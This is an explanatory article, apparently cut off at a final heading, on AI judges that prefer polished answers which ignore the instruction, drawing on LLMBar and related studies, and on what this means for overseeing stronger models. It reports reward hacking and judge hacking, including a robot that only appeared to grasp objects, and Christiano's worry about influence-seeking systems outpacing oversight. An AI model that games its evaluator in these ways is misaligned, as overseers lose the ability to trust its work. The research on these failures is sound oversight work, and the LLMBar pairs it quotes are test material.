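# Judges swayed by impressive answers that ignore the instruction, and what this says about overseeing stronger models

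## What is an AI judge, and why would it have to judge models stronger than itself?

An AI judge is a language model that scores another model's answer or picks the better of two. According to *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026), language models took over so much of this work mainly because human raters are slow and expensive, and because older automatic measures often agree poorly with human opinion on complex or creative tasks. Those measures compare an answer's wording with a reference text. The model being judged is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, and developers may train the policy on the judge's verdicts.

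Suppose a user pastes in a news article about a flood barrier and asks for a one-sentence summary. One model replies that the town will build the barrier by 2030 and pay for it with a property tax. Another replies with five elegant paragraphs on the river, the engineering and the politics of the tax, all faithful to the article. The judge sees the request and both replies, and has to choose the better reply.

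The plain sentence does better on compliance, which is whether an answer does what the instruction asked. Correctness is a separate matter. If the article names the state as the payer, the plain sentence is wrong, though it still has the form the user wanted, and the essay is right but far too long. On a maths problem, compliance and correctness nearly coincide, because the instruction asks for the right answer. Polish covers fluency, length, format and tone, which can impress a reader without making an answer compliant or correct. Persuasiveness is how strongly an answer moves a judge towards accepting it, whether or not it is right.

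Polish is different from persuasiveness, though the two are easy to confuse. Polish is a property of the text, and anyone can measure some of it by counting words or headings. Persuasiveness depends on who is judging, so the same essay may persuade one judge but not another. An answer with little polish can also be persuasive, such as a false proof written in plain prose whose error is hard to find.

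Researchers built a test set, LLMBar, from pairs much like the sentence and the essay. There is some reason to expect AI judges to struggle with such pairs. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025), a critical review of the use of AI judges, cites evidence that they often follow their own reading of a criterion instead of the definition in the prompt, and that they mix up criteria such as fluency and relevance, so that a score for one partly measures the other.

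### How a judge reaches a verdict

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) was the first systematic study of using language models as judges. A judge can grade a single answer, or it can compare two answers and name the better one or declare a tie. Either way, the prompt may include a reference solution. Comparison picks up finer differences, but the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Grading answers singly takes fewer judgments, but the grades tend to shift when the judge changes. The study found that GPT-4, then the strongest judge, agreed with human raters more than 80% of the time, about as often as the humans agreed with each other, which did a lot to make the method accepted.

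The same study found that verdicts depend on the order of the answers, an effect called position bias. Zheng and colleagues showed the judge pairs of very similar answers, each in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders in 65% of cases, and Claude-v1 in 23.8%. The test was hard, because even people could not always tell the answers apart. But newer judges have the problem too. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that reversing the order produced inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the older Llama3-8B-Instruct.

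The usual remedy is to ask the judge twice, swapping the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times, and otherwise call a tie. Another option is to average the two results. Grading one answer at a time doesn't fully avoid the problem. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found that judges favour scores at particular positions in the list of options.

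Swapping the order of the answers doesn't correct for polish, because a judge that prefers the five-paragraph essay will choose it in either position. To test a similar bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list without adding any information, and pasted the redundant copy above the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each judged the padded version better in 91.3% of cases, while GPT-4 did so in only 8.7%.

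### What the verdicts are for

The most visible use of a judge's verdicts is ranking models. Two models answer the same questions, and the one that wins more comparisons ranks higher. Another use is selecting answers. In best-of-N sampling, a system drafts several replies to one request and shows the user the one the judge scores highest.

The third use, training, has the largest consequences. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which grew out of work such as *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), has three steps according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). Developers start with a language model that can follow requests. They collect human preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Then the policy, the language model being trained, writes answers, the reward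 model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Lambert calls the reward a proxy at best and warns that training can over-optimize it.

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces human raters with an AI judge. In the standard version, the judge's preferences train the reward model. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) also tried using the judge's ratings directly as the reward. They asked the judge to rate each answer from 1 to 10, weighted each number by the probability the judge gave it, then added up the results and rescaled the sum. On summarisation, human evaluators preferred both the RLAIF and RLHF policies to the starting model, 71% and 73% of the time respectively, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lee and colleagues estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones, which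 helps explain why developers adopted the method.

*Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) describes human feedback as noisy with little bias, and AI feedback as biased with little noise. A tired rater's mistakes mostly cancel out over thousands of comparisons, but an AI judge's consistent preference for long answers does not, and training passes it on to the policy. A verdict in favour of the essay might make a ranking slightly less accurate or give one user a poor reply, but when used as a reward, it teaches the policy to write essays when users ask for sentences. For the same reason, mistaken approval does more damage in training than mistaken rejection. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, argue that wrongly accepting an answer teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is fine,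 whereas wrongly rejecting one only withholds a reward.

### Why the judge may be the weaker model

An AI judge need not be weaker than the model it judges. In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues had a large model label answers to train a much smaller one. A labeller the same size as the model being trained did nearly as well, and evaluators preferred the resulting summaries to the starting model's 68% of the time. A developer who has a better model can use it as the judge. The difficulty arises when the model being trained is, or soon will be, the best one the developer has.

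Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, call it natural for a previous-generation model to judge the training of the next one. The new model could grade itself, but the developer is still trying to find out whether its answers deserve trust. It may also favour its own answers. Zheng and colleagues saw GPT-4 and Claude-v1 rate their own answers more highly than human raters did, though the researchers had too little data to be sure of the cause.

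The experiment by Kenton and colleagues recreates the situation in which a judge oversees a model that becomes stronger than it. The model being trained, called the policy, is a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model. The judge is the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they leave unchanged throughout. The judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out maths problems by itself. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it.

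Using people instead of AI judges gets harder as the work becomes longer or more specialised. Simple judgements can be quick: *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* puts 5,000 labels at about five hours of labour, which is under four seconds a label. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) gave people five minutes to answer multiple-choice questions about stories of some 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Working alone, four of the five participants got about 49% right. The fifth got 89%, and the researchers excluded that participant because they wanted supervisors who lacked something the model had. More time would have helped these readers, but most people could not check a specialist's diagnosis even with more time. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) counts both expertise and human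 labour towards an organisation's capacity for oversight, and adds that organisations may not use all their capacity because of cost or negligence.

A third reason is that many tasks have no answer key. Where an outside check exists, developers hardly need a judge, because a program can compare a maths answer with the solution, or run code against tests, and assign the reward. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that this applies to their own maths problems. They hide the known answers from the judge and use them only to measure the results. The method is meant for tasks such as summaries of very long documents, open-ended research and questions of value. Elasky and colleagues add creative writing and the design of scientific experiments.

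For tasks of this kind, a developer can at least give the judge a rubric, a list of points to check. Lambert reprints one for a request to suggest artefacts for a museum exhibit. It lists including exactly five distinct artefacts as a hard rule and engaging language as a lesser principle, which comes close to spelling out the difference between compliance and polish for the judge. This should help if the judge sticks to the rubric, but the evidence Chehbouni and colleagues collect on whether judges do so is not reassuring.

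Research on supervising models whose work the supervisor cannot fully check is called scalable oversight. Bowman and colleagues define it as the ability to supervise models reliably in a way that still works once the models reach and pass human level. *Confirmation bias* (2025) defines it more generally as a weaker system reliably supervising a stronger one. Proposed methods include debate, in which a second model argues against the first before the judge decides.

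The capability gap is how much more able the policy is than its judge at a particular task. Elasky and colleagues measured how often each model solved problems unaided. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles with coloured grids, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 solved 60.5%, while its predecessor Opus 4.5, which served as its judge, solved 28.8%. The gap was much smaller for one of their pairs on programming problems, where the larger Qwen model solved 73.7% and its smaller judge solved 65.2%.

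Solve rates may not be the right measure, however, since a judge does not have to solve the problems itself. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) instead compares the judge's skill at telling right answers from wrong ones with the policy's skill at producing right ones. By that comparison, a model that solves fewer problems than the policy could still be good enough to judge the policy's answers.

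### When checking is easier than producing, and when it is not

Much of the hope for weak judges rests on the possibility that checking an answer can be easier than producing one. People can recognise names that they could not have recalled. A standard example from computer science is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route through a network that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Finding such a route can take an enormous search, but a proposed route can be checked by following it once. For language models, *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives a proof that learning to verify does not require learning to generate, because a model can learn to score correct responses above incorrect ones while its own chance of writing a correct one grows by no more than a constant factor.

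The advantage is not universal. *The Future of Facts* (2026) cites one test in which the model Qwen-2 was no better at verifying answers to factual questions than at producing them, and other work in which models were better at producing than at verifying. The paper disputes that the first result shows verification has no advantage for facts. Facts might be harder to verify because a date, unlike a proposed route, has no steps to check, so a judge that does not know the date can only assess whether it looks right.

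Judges also fail at checks they could easily do, because the answer they are judging misleads them. Zheng and colleagues describe an elementary maths problem that GPT-4 could solve when asked separately but graded wrongly after reading the proposed answers. In 20 trials with maths questions, GPT-4 accepted an incorrect answer 14 times. Asking it to reason step by step reduced this to 6, and giving it a reference solution reduced it to 3.

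Wang gives a later example with a judge almost five times the size of the policy. The policy correctly worked out, in fluent prose, that Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 8 and Quincy drew 28, but it added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge still gave it a reward of 0.82 out of 1. This is a single case, but a striking one, because the only error was in a simple sum. Wang's explanation is that a judge without a reference answer scores how plausible an answer seems rather than whether it is correct.

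Checking the one-sentence summary is easier still. A few lines of code can tell one sentence from five paragraphs, so a judge that picks the essay doesn't lack the knowledge to choose correctly, and no capability gap is needed to explain its mistake. This makes the mistake hard to interpret. It may show that judges favor polish even when the fault is obvious, in which case a stronger model's subtler faults should get past them more easily, and training should lead the model to those faults. Or it may show only that some judges were weak and some tests contrived, and that better judges will check the length.

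## How often do judges prefer an impressive answer that ignores the instruction?

The finding goes back to LLMBar, a test set that Zeng, Yu and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (2023). It contains pairs of answers in which one follows the instruction and the other does not. On the pairs they designed to mislead, GPT-4 with a plain prompt was right 73.1% of the time, and two weaker judges were right only about a third of the time.

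Zeng and colleagues thought that existing tests of judges measured taste as much as quality. In one popular dataset, human raters agreed with each other on only 66% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. One of its instructions asked for any question with a yes-or-no answer, and the two replies asked whether the reader had eaten lunch and whether the reader had attended the meeting. The dataset labeled one reply as better, but a judge that disagrees with such a label hasn't made a mistake.

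LLMBar has 419 pairs of answers. The natural set contains 100 pairs drawn from existing preference data, after the researchers discarded or rewrote any pair without an objectively better answer. The adversarial set contains the other 319, which they made so that the wrong answer would tend to be more polished.

### How the researchers made the misleading pairs

The largest group of adversarial pairs, called Neighbor, has 134 pairs. For each instruction, the researchers searched the same dataset for the most similar instruction that was still different enough to need a different answer. A small model, an instruction-tuned LLaMA-7B, answered the original instruction. The wrong answer was the dataset's existing reply to the similar instruction, which came from a generally stronger source (OpenAI's text-davinci-003, ChatGPT or a person).

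One instruction is to find the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. A similar instruction is to explain how to calculate the surface area of a cube in general. The correct answer in the finished pair is just the number 96. The wrong answer explains in two sentences how to get the area from the side length and gives the formula, but never applies it to this cube. The small model had answered 144, and the researchers corrected the number by hand.

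Neighbor is relevant to overseeing stronger models because one of the two models that wrote the answers was slightly more capable than the other. But GPT-4, the best judge in the study, was more capable than both, so it was not a weak judge evaluating a stronger model. The answer from the stronger of the two writers was also an ordinary response to a different question, rather than an attempt to persuade anyone.

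For another 92 pairs, called GPTInst, GPT-4 wrote the similar instruction and ChatGPT answered it. In one pair, the user asks what "smaller fish to fry" means, and the wrong answer explains "bigger fish to fry".

For the 47 GPTOut pairs, the researchers told GPT-4 to write a reply that looked correct but didn't really help, and to make the fault hard to notice. This was the only group in which they instructed a model to mislead. Most of GPT-4's replies were either correct or obviously bad, so the researchers threw them out. Some of the remaining labels are debatable. When a user asks for a nickname, the answer labeled wrong offers "Nickname", and the one labeled right first asks for an interesting personal fact, but a user who wanted a nickname straight away might be annoyed by both.

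The researchers wrote the last 46 pairs themselves, also to mislead judges. In one pair, the instruction is a question about what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The right answer is that there was an independence referendum. The wrong one is a long paragraph on Catalan culture, the economy and the independence movement that doesn't mention the vote.

Before writing pairs by hand, the researchers filtered their candidate pairs using four ChatGPT-based judges with different prompts. Each judge compared the two answers in both orders, which made eight verdicts per pair. The researchers kept a pair only if at least half of its verdicts were wrong. They then checked the remaining pairs by hand and corrected or discarded the faulty ones.

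To see whether people could do the task, two of the paper's authors who had not made the pairs judged a random sample. They agreed on 57 of 60 adversarial pairs, or 95%, and on 18 of 20 natural ones. With only 60 adversarial pairs, the true agreement rate on them could plausibly be from about 86% to 98%. Both judges were also experts asked to pick the answer that better followed the instruction. Zeng and colleagues think that an engaging tone often sways people too.

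### What the judges chose

Each judge evaluated every pair twice, once in each order. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts for some of the judges and prompts. The last column is the plain average of the four adversarial groups, so the 46 hand-written pairs count as much as the 134 Neighbor pairs. Weighting every pair equally would lower GPT-4's 73.1% to about 71%.

| Judge and prompt | Natural | Neighbor | GPTInst | GPTOut | Manual | Adversarial average |
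|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | 93.5 | 64.2 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 75.0 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4, with rules | 95.5 | 78.7 | 86.4 | 77.7 | 80.4 | 80.8 |
| GPT-4, with rules, reasoning first | 94.5 | 75.0 | 83.2 | 74.5 | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4, with rules, own checklist and own answer | 96.0 | 85.4 | 89.7 | 72.3 | 83.7 | 82.8 |
| PaLM 2, plain prompt | 82.0 | 51.1 | 66.8 | 62.8 | 62.0 | 60.7 |
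| LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, plain prompt | 77.0 | 19.0 | 25.5 | 55.3 | 30.4 | 32.6 |
| ChatGPT, plain prompt | 79.0 | 17.9 | 29.3 | 43.6 | 37.0 | 32.0 |
| Reward model, human preferences | 70.0 | 38.1 | 30.4 | 51.1 | 32.6 | 38.0 |
| Reward model, AI preferences | 68.0 | 17.9 | 20.7 | 59.6 | 26.1 | 31.1 |

GPT-4 did worst on Neighbor, mainly because it consistently chose the wrong answer rather than because of position bias. It gave the same verdict in both orders on 89.6% of the 134 pairs. Together with its accuracy, this implies that its verdict changed with the order on only 14 pairs and was wrong both times on 41, errors that asking twice in swapped order would not have caught.

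Under the plain prompt, GPT-4 had to select the better output for the instruction, with no definition of "better". Under the rules, it had to put precise execution of the instruction ahead of helpfulness and detail, and mark down answers that contained more or less than the user had asked for. With the rules, GPT-4's error rate on Neighbor fell from about 36% to 21%. A good part of the original failure may therefore have come from GPT-4 reading the task differently and counting a fuller explanation of cubes as the better reply. The rules also make the comparison with people fairer, since the two experts knew what to look for.

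With the best prompt, GPT-4 first wrote up to three questions specific to the instruction, such as whether a reply contains exactly three health tips, and also wrote its own answer to compare with the others. Average accuracy rose to 82.8%, about 12 points below the experts' agreement. Compared with the plain prompt, accuracy was much higher on Neighbor but slightly lower on GPTOut. The researchers had warned that GPT-4 might have an unfair advantage on the GPTOut pairs, because it wrote the wrong answers. There are only 47 of these pairs, so the difference could be chance. Still, a checklist is well suited to catching an answer to the wrong question, and there is less reason to expect it to catch a reply that addresses the right question but has a hidden flaw.

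In practice, judges don't always get such helpful prompts. In *ReIFE*, Liu, Shi and colleagues (2024) used LLMBar to test the prompts from three popular rankings of language models. GPT-4o scored 84.5% on the adversarial pairs with the simple prompt and rules, but between 70.2% and 78.8% with the rankings' more elaborate prompts.

The two reward models' results are the most worrying in the table, because a reward model's scores are used directly in training. The model trained on human preferences scored 38%, and the one trained on AI preferences scored 31%. On pairs like these, a policy trained with either model would usually get the higher reward for the wrong answer. Both were small research models, and neither did well even on the natural pairs, so their results are weak evidence about the reward models that large developers use.

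### Why asking for reasoning first made GPT-4 worse

Asking a model to reason before it answers usually helps. In the study by Zheng and colleagues, it more than halved GPT-4's wrong verdicts on maths questions. But on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, it lowered GPT-4's average accuracy from 80.8% to 76.6%, with the rules in the prompt both times, and accuracy fell in all four groups of pairs. PaLM 2 lost about ten points, while ChatGPT and LLaMA-2 gained two or three but stayed below 40%.

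Zeng and colleagues read the reasoning and found that it often favoured the more polished answer even more strongly than the bare verdicts did. This makes sense, because a judge can find a lot to praise in a paragraph on Catalonia but can say little about a one-line answer except that it is right. Once the judge has listed the long answer's merits, a verdict against it would contradict what the judge has just written. A maths problem, by contrast, has steps to check, and writing them out exposes errors.

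In another experiment in the same study, the researchers put a request for an unhelpful reply in front of ordinary instructions, which made the unhelpful answer correct. An earlier version of ChatGPT chose correctly 84.7% of the time with the rules alone, but only 29.7% of the time when it reasoned first. In its reasoning, it often left out the request for an unhelpful reply and argued, accurately, that the other answer was more helpful.

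*The Comparative Trap* (2024) examined the explanations behind 100 wrong verdicts on LLMBar and found that some judges reasoned correctly about the answers but still chose the wrong one. It also found that judges did better on the adversarial pairs when they scored each answer alone, and attributed this to side-by-side comparison amplifying their biases. Zeng and colleagues had found no significant difference between the two methods for GPT-4, which averaged 74.0% with separate scores. Probes, which read a model's internal activations, could help test whether a judge that describes an answer's fault and still picks it internally represents the other answer as better.

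### Judges trained for the job

Several groups had trained small open models specifically as judges and reported that they nearly matched GPT-4. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested four of these judges on material unlike their training data. JudgeLM, one of the four, scored 82.4% on its own test set, where GPT-4 scored 84.2%. But on LLMBar's adversarial groups, the four judges scored between 16.5% and 46.8%, all below chance.

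Huang and colleagues suspect that the judges had learned to rely on surface features that happened to go with good answers in their training data. If longer and smoother answers usually deserve to win, a judge can score well on a typical test set without ever checking the instruction. LLMBar separates the two, and the score collapses. (The GPT-4 figures in this study are identical to those of Zeng and colleagues, so they are best not counted as a second measurement.)

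These judges had also become bad at following instructions. When the researchers asked two of them to assess a particular aspect of an answer, such as its factual accuracy, the results were about the same as with the judges' standard prompts. Better prompting, which had helped GPT-4 so much, would probably have helped these judges little.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the bias arises because training a model to write fluent, wordy text also teaches it to prefer such text. A judge built on DeBERTa, a model that classifies text but does not write it, did better than all four judges on every adversarial group. This evidence is thin, since the DeBERTa judge still scored below chance on three of the four groups.

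Judges with more recent training do better but still miss many of these pairs. *VERA* (2026) reports scores of 65% and 70% for judges with 8 and 14 billion parameters. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) finds that even strong judges are still prone to several biases.

### Did the filter manufacture the failure?

An obvious objection to all the LLMBar results is that the researchers threw away pairs that ChatGPT mostly got right and then reported that judges did badly on the rest.

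Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) studied this kind of filtering in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, before AI judges became common. They used 18 language models in turn to remove the easy items from four standard datasets. Every model then scored lower, but the score of the model used as the filter fell most. That model usually dropped several places in the ranking, and never rose. They also tested two datasets of questions that people had written to fool one model. That model scored well below chance, while most of the others scored near chance. They advise against using the model behind the filter to measure how hard a test is.

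That advice means setting aside ChatGPT's 32% score on LLMBar. The filter kept pairs because ChatGPT failed on them, so a low score was almost guaranteed.

LLaMA-2 played no part in the filter and still scored 32.6%, whereas a judge that couldn't tell the answers apart would have scored about 50%. Its results on Neighbor imply that it chose the wrong answer in both orders on 100 of the 134 pairs. A judge can only be wrong this consistently if it can tell the answers apart and prefers the wrong one. Filtering on ChatGPT's mistakes can't create that preference in LLaMA-2, but it does make a real weakness look more common than it is, by selecting pairs on which both models prefer the wrong answer.

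Liu and colleagues gave 38 models the same prompt, and their results support this reading. The smallest LLaMA-2 model scored 49.5% on the adversarial pairs and 42.5% on the natural ones, so it seems to have had little ability to identify the better answers. The largest scored 80.0% on the natural pairs but 32.4% on the adversarial ones, so a model evidently needs some ability before the adversarial pairs can mislead it.

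Bad labels could also push scores below chance, if the answers marked as worse were really the better ones. Phang and colleagues found that filtering with stronger models favours items on which human annotators disagree. In LLMBar, though, the researchers checked every pair after filtering, and annotators agreed on the sampled adversarial pairs at least as often as on the natural ones. A few labels, like the one in the nickname example, may be doubtful, but they can't account for 100 wrong verdicts out of 134.

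An appendix to the LLMBar study reports something closer to an unfiltered test. The researchers again paired an answer from the small LLaMA model with one from a stronger source. They then added a requirement to the instruction that only the weaker answer happened to meet, such as using exactly 23 words or avoiding the letter f, and stated that this requirement took priority over quality. They describe no filtering by ChatGPT, though they chose the final 89 pairs by hand. GPT-4 scored between 40% and 56%, depending on the prompt, and LLaMA-2 and PaLM 2 scored about 20% with the rules alone.

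Language models have difficulty counting words and letters, which explains some of this failure. But judges who couldn't count and had no other preference would score about 50% by guessing. The weaker judges scored much lower, which suggests that they chose the better-written answer when they couldn't check the requirement. This is closer to the worry about overseeing stronger models than anything in Neighbor, even though a short program could have checked these answers.

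These scores don't measure how often judges err in ordinary use. The adversarial set is a stress test of how a judge behaves when polish and compliance conflict. On the natural pairs, GPT-4 with a plain prompt was right 93.5% of the time, which is hard to distinguish from the two experts' agreement on 18 of 20. But even the natural set isn't a random sample of what judges see, because the researchers removed or rewrote every pair without a clear winner. To estimate an ordinary error rate, one would also need to know how often the more polished answer is the one that ignores the instruction, which Zeng and colleagues did not measure. If this were true of 5% of the pairs in some application, and the judge failed on 30% of those, it would make this mistake on 1.5% of all pairs. If it were true of half the pairs, the figure would be 15%.

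### Style against substance

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) looked for the same weakness without building misleading pairs. They used Arena-Hard-Auto, a ranking based on 500 questions, in which an AI judge compares each model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. They asked the judge for an overall preference and separate ones on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness.

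Across the models, the style score rose and fell almost exactly with the overall score, with an average correlation of 0.999 over four judges. The correlation was 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. These figures don't prove that style drove the overall scores. Each judge gave both the style and overall scores, so it may have liked an answer for other reasons and raised the style score to match. Models that are better overall may also write better.

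Their second experiment is more informative because the researchers changed the answers themselves. They altered the top-scoring model's answers in one way at a time and had the judge, here the small GPT-4o mini, score them again. Making one important fact in each answer wrong lowered the model's score by 13%. Compressing the answers as far as possible, with instructions to keep every factual claim, lowered it by 63%. Rewriting them in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%.

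The changes differ in size, since sarcasm affects every sentence and the false claim only one. The judge may also have missed some of the errors because it lacked knowledge, not because it gave correctness too little weight. These objections don't explain the result for the compressed answers as easily, unless the compression removed more than the researchers intended. The experiment tested correctness rather than compliance, so it shows a judge undervaluing substance but doesn't show that it would accept an answer to the wrong question. Feuer and colleagues caution that they studied a single ranking and that other set-ups could behave differently.

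They also compared models before and after training on preferences between answers. For one model, this training more than doubled the score the judge gave it, from 18.0 to 40.8. But on tests with known answers, the model's score for following instructions rose only from 36.6 to 38.5, which is within the margin of error, and its score for world knowledge fell from 23.6 to 21.8. Its safety score improved from 43.9 to 48.9.

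## How does that preference become a warning about stronger models?

Treating the LLMBar results as a warning about stronger models takes an argument with five premises:

1. Judges reward something besides compliance.
2. A policy can vary that something separately from compliance.
3. Selecting answers by a judge's verdicts, or training on those verdicts, favours answers with more of it.
4. More capable policies can produce more of it.
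5. Judges do not improve fast enough to compensate.

If all five are true, a judge's approval becomes weaker evidence of compliance as policies improve. A stronger conclusion, that past some point choosing the judge's favorite answer gives worse compliance than choosing at random, also requires that more appealing answers tend to be less compliant. The summary of the flood barrier article fits this assumption, because every extra paragraph adds interest and breaks the instruction.

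Some of the premises are better supported than others. LLMBar supports the first. The rewriting experiment by Feuer and colleagues supports the second, since changing only the tone changed the scores substantially. The third is nearly true by definition, provided the policy's answers differ in whatever the judge rewards. Most of the dispute is about the last two, which no test of fixed judges on fixed pairs can settle.

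### Where the argument comes from

*Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray about joint work with DeepMind, describes the best-known early example. A robot whose task was to grasp objects learned from people who compared video clips of its behaviour. It ended up placing its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it.

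The first three premises fit this case well. The evaluators rewarded what looked like a grasp, the robot's hand could look right without holding anything, and training favoured the movements the evaluators approved of. But the robot was not more capable than its evaluators, and adding thick white lines to the scene solved the problem by making depth easier to see.

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, the paper behind the post, describes a similar case. When the researchers collected feedback only at the start of training, a program learning the video game Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, which led to endless rallies. Collecting fresh feedback throughout training prevented this kind of failure. In both cases, people could fix the problem because they could see what had gone wrong.

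In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) argues that such repairs will eventually stop working. He writes that trial and error can discover what persuades Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether electing her would help create the society Bob wants. He draws the same contrast between persuading people and helping them work out what is true. He expects people to cope for a while by noticing problems and improving their measures, until the job becomes too hard for human reasoning. He also thinks that attempts to suppress influence-seeking AI systems depend on the overseer understanding more than the systems do. This is a version of the fifth premise, and Christiano supports it with reasoning rather than measurements.

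Zeng and colleagues, who created LLMBar, worried that poor judges would lead researchers to advance models that are good at imitating effective assistants instead of doing the task. They did not connect this worry to stronger models, but Kenton and colleagues do. They write that judge hacking gets worse precisely when the judge is weaker than the policy, and they expect a person overseeing a slightly superhuman system to face the same problem.

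*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which discusses AI agents that do safety research, argues that optimisation concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Training removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the others, so this can happen even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead anyone.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with hypothetical numbers shows when selecting answers by a judge's score helps and when it backfires.

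A policy writes 16 answers to one request, and the system keeps the answer with the highest score. Each answer has some amount of compliance, *c*, and some amount of appeal, *s*. Appeal covers everything else that raises the score, whether polish or a persuasive argument. Both follow normal distributions with a mean of zero. Compliance has a standard deviation of 1 and appeal has a standard deviation of σ. Their correlation is −0.5, so the more appealing answers tend to comply less. The judge's score is

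J = c + 0.5s

With normal distributions, expected compliance changes in a straight line with the score. The slope of that line is the covariance of *c* and *J* divided by the variance of *J*:

Cov(c, J) = 1 + 0.5 × (−0.5σ) = 1 − 0.25σ

Var(J) = 1 − 0.5σ + 0.25σ²

The highest of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.766 standard deviations above the mean. The winning score is therefore about 1.766 × √Var(J), and multiplying it by the slope gives the winner's expected compliance:

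1.766 × (1 − 0.25σ) / √(1 − 0.5σ + 0.25σ²)

An answer chosen at random has an expected compliance of zero, so this expression is the change that comes from using the judge.

The same assumptions determine how often the judge picks the more compliant of two random answers. If *r* is the correlation between compliance and score, the judge's accuracy is ½ + arcsin(r)/π. In two thirds of random pairs, the more appealing answer is the less compliant one, and all the judge's errors fall on those pairs. The last column of the table gives its accuracy on them.

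| Spread of appeal (σ) | Change in compliance, best of 16 | Accuracy, all pairs | Accuracy, conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.53 | 83% | 75% |
| 2 | +0.88 | 67% | 50% |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 6 | −0.33 | 44% | 16% |

When σ is 2, the judge performs at chance on the conflicting pairs, yet using it still raises compliance by 0.88 standard deviations. Chance-level accuracy on such pairs therefore doesn't prove that a judge does harm. In this example, the benefit disappears only when that accuracy falls to 25%. LLMBar's scores can't be compared with these figures because the researchers filtered the pairs for difficulty. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) derives a related link between a reward model's accuracy on pairs and the loss from optimising against it, assuming that the model's errors are normally distributed and unrelated to true quality.

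The gain disappears at σ = 4 because two effects cancel. Choosing a high score selects for compliance directly, but it also selects for appeal, which is negatively correlated with compliance. Without that correlation, the gain would shrink as appeal became more variable but never reach zero, and at σ = 6 it would still be +0.56.

The negative correlation fits requests for brevity, where adding material makes an answer richer but less compliant. On many other requests, though, the better attempts are probably also better written.

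The calculation is an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the general case, in which a score is the sum of a goal and an error that may be correlated with it. They call the law benign when selecting ever higher scores keeps raising the goal, even though the score becomes less informative about differences among the top answers. They prove that this happens when the goal and the error are both normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error.

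In the worked example, the error is 0.5s, so their condition holds only when σ is below 2. Selection does harm only when σ is above 4, where the error varies more than twice as much as compliance. Changing the correlation would move this threshold, but the error would always have to vary more than compliance does. A judge that likes polish only a little too much doesn't meet this demanding condition.

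### A race between judge and policy

Halving the judge's weight on appeal, from 0.5 to 0.25, doubles the σ at which the gain disappears, from 4 to 8. Judges that give appeal less weight can therefore offset an increase in the answers' appeal.

So far only the spread of appeal has grown, which is unfair to the policy. A more capable policy may also vary more in compliance, for instance on hard tasks where some of its attempts now succeed. Let τ be the standard deviation of compliance and *w* the judge's weight on appeal, with the correlation still at −0.5. Then

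Cov(c, J) = τ² − 0.5wτσ = τ(τ − 0.5wσ)

and selection helps as long as 0.5 × w × σ/τ is less than 1. With the original weight and σ = 6, doubling τ from 1 to 2 turns the loss of 0.33 into a gain of 0.67.

The policy's development determines σ/τ, and the judge's development determines *w*. Suppose the product starts at 0.5, as it does when σ is 2, and each new generation of policies raises σ/τ by half. If each new generation of judges cuts *w* by a third, the product stays at 0.5. If it cuts *w* by only a quarter, the product grows by 12.5% each time and passes 1 in the sixth generation. In both cases, someone who looked only at the judges would see them improve every generation. Christiano's prediction that people will manage for a while and then fall behind matches the second case.

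When almost every answer complies, τ is small and the judge chooses mainly on appeal, but the expected loss is also small because it can never exceed 0.88τ in this example. The calculation suggests that the largest losses are possible on tasks at the edge of the policy's ability, where some attempts succeed and others fail. A weaker judge is likely to find those tasks hard too.

### What the calculation leaves out

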